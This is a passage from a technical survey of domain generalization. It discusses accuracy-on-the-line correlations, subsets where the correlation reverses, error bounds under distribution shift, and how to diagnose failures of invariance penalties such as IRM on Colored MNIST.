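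This analysis assumes that the true function is linear and that its weights point in a random direction. Patil and colleagues found that training data is enough to choose λ under the same condition. The results probably differ because a network of limited width can only approximate the true function, and how much the approximation adds to the test error depends on the test inputs.

### Accuracy on the line

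*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports strong correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across many models. The test domains included variants of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Where such a correlation holds, a learner may not need an invariance penalty, and a penalty that lowers in-distribution accuracy would tend to lower out-of-distribution accuracy too.

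The formal version transforms accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. For some slope a and tolerance ε, every model f should satisfy

|Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy of f) − a · Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy of f)| ≤ ε.

With a = 2 and ε = 0, a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy has about 74% accuracy in the test domain, and one with 95% has about 79%.

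Theory supports a similar relationship in a narrow case. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that out-of-distribution squared error is an exact linear function of in-distribution error as the width varies, for random-feature networks with no ridge penalty and more features than examples. The relationship is approximate with a penalty, and it clearly fails with fewer features than examples.

Teney and colleagues (2023) tested a more diverse set of models and also found exceptions on some real datasets. Sanyal and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative.

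A positive correlation can also hide a negative one among part of the test data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Over the whole test set, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86. They then searched for a large subset with the lowest possible correlation, and found 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays for which it was −0.60. For these X-rays, models that did better in training tended to do worse at test. The share of such test examples varied a lot between datasets:

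| Test data | Largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | About 75% |
| Toxic comments | About 50% |
| VLCS | 30% |
| Terra Incognita | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 6% |

A search through so many subsets could find a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using some models and measured the correlation on others. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a weak one. The reversal therefore seems real. But the search needs the test labels, and a doctor would struggle to tell which new patients belong to the affected group. One of the clearer signs is a category of lung-lining conditions, which 68% of the subset have, compared with 61% of all test patients.

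### What the correlation can guarantee

Suppose researchers have measured many models in both domains and found a = 2 and ε = 0.2. If a new model with 95% in-distribution accuracy follows the same pattern, its test accuracy is between 76.5% and 82.2%. This would save labelling effort, since only the earlier models needed test labels.

Turning this into a guarantee requires an assumption about models much like the fifth position's assumption about domains. Suppose the new model and 19 others are drawn at random from one population, and the line was fitted to a separate group of models. Then the chance that the new model falls further below the line than all 19 others is at most 5%. This bound doesn't cover a model trained in a new way, for example with an unfamiliar penalty, because that model isn't a draw from the same population.

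The formal property can't hold for every possible model. In the pixel example, x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ both make no errors in training, but one is always right at test and the other is always wrong. The correlation is also specific to one pair of domains, so a line fitted at one hospital may have the wrong slope for another. And a strong correlation can hold even if every model has poor accuracy.

### Bounds computed for real shifts

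Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested whether the divergence theory of Ben-David and colleagues explains how well plain training works in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021). Across many models on three datasets, the theory did not explain the results tightly. Other measures, including the entropy of a model's predictions, predicted test accuracy better, but no theorem connects these measures to test accuracy.

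Ye and colleagues used Office-Home to examine the assumption behind their own bound. For about two million learned features, they plotted the variation within the training domains and the variation once the test domain is included. When the plot included uninformative features, some features barely varied in training but varied widely overall, so no expansion function fitted. They could draw one after keeping only features with an informativeness of at least 0.15. But a suitable function exists for any finite set of features, as long as none has exactly zero variation in training, so the plot can't show that a new feature will stay within the same limit. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no number for the test error.

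Some bounds are informative for real shifts, including Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement-discrepancy bound and the bound of about 36% for the census data, but neither is guaranteed to hold without test labels. Tripuraneni and colleagues mention a non-vacuous bound by Kumar and colleagues (2020) for a domain that changes gradually while the model retrains on its own predictions.

A labelled sample from the test domain gives a much tighter bound on error. In DomainBed, plain training had an average error of 20.7% on the PACS sketches. If a finished model had that error on all 3,929 sketches, its expected error on further sketches from the same source would be at most 22.7%, with 95% confidence.

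### A bad penalty or a false assumption

Defenders of invariance penalties reply that most benchmarks don't contain the shifts these penalties are for. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on misleading features. When those conditions hold, the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show this correlation, so a tie with plain training on those datasets is weak evidence about whether a penalty removes misleading features. They recommend building benchmarks from natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

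This is a fair objection to many negative results, but it doesn't show that the penalties work. If harmful shifts are also rare where people use models, plain training remains a sensible default. The objection also doesn't apply to Colored MNIST, which contains a harmful shift. Without test labels, IRM beat plain training there by only half a point.

Whether penalties lower out-of-distribution error may depend on the training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. Each method's worst accuracy over the domains remained far below its median accuracy when colour and label had the usual relationship in the new domain, but the gap became much smaller when that relationship was reversed. The methods were the same in both cases, but only the reversed domain gave them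 evidence that colour was unreliable.

A more complete experiment would include a reference predictor that satisfies the assumption by design. For Colored MNIST, this could be a network of the same kind trained on grey versions of the images, since it can't use colour. Researchers would measure its test error and also its value on the penalised training objective, then compare both with those of the model that the penalty produced. If the penalised model fails at test, the comparison points to a cause:

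| Result for the reference predictor | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|
| High test error | The assumption is false, or the stable features carry too little information |
| Low test error, but a worse training objective than the penalised model at every λ | The penalty is wrong for the assumption, or there are too few training domains |
| Low test error and a better training objective at the chosen λ | Training failed to find the best solution |
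| Low test error, and the penalised model succeeds at some other λ | The selection rule chose the wrong weight |

Adding training domains would distinguish between the two causes in the second row. In Kamath and colleagues' example, a predictor that used colour had an IRMv1 penalty of zero. More domains of the same type would not have helped, so the penalty itself was the cause. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' example with two environmental features, a third training domain would have revealed the problem.

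Real photographs have no equivalent of the grey images. Researchers could instead look for a reference predictor by training with the penalty on every domain, including labelled data from the test domain. If they find features on which one predictor works well in every domain, the assumption could hold for those domains, and they can investigate why training without the test domain missed those features. If they find none, the assumption may be false, or the search may have failed. To tell which, they could first run the same search on artificial data known to contain such features.
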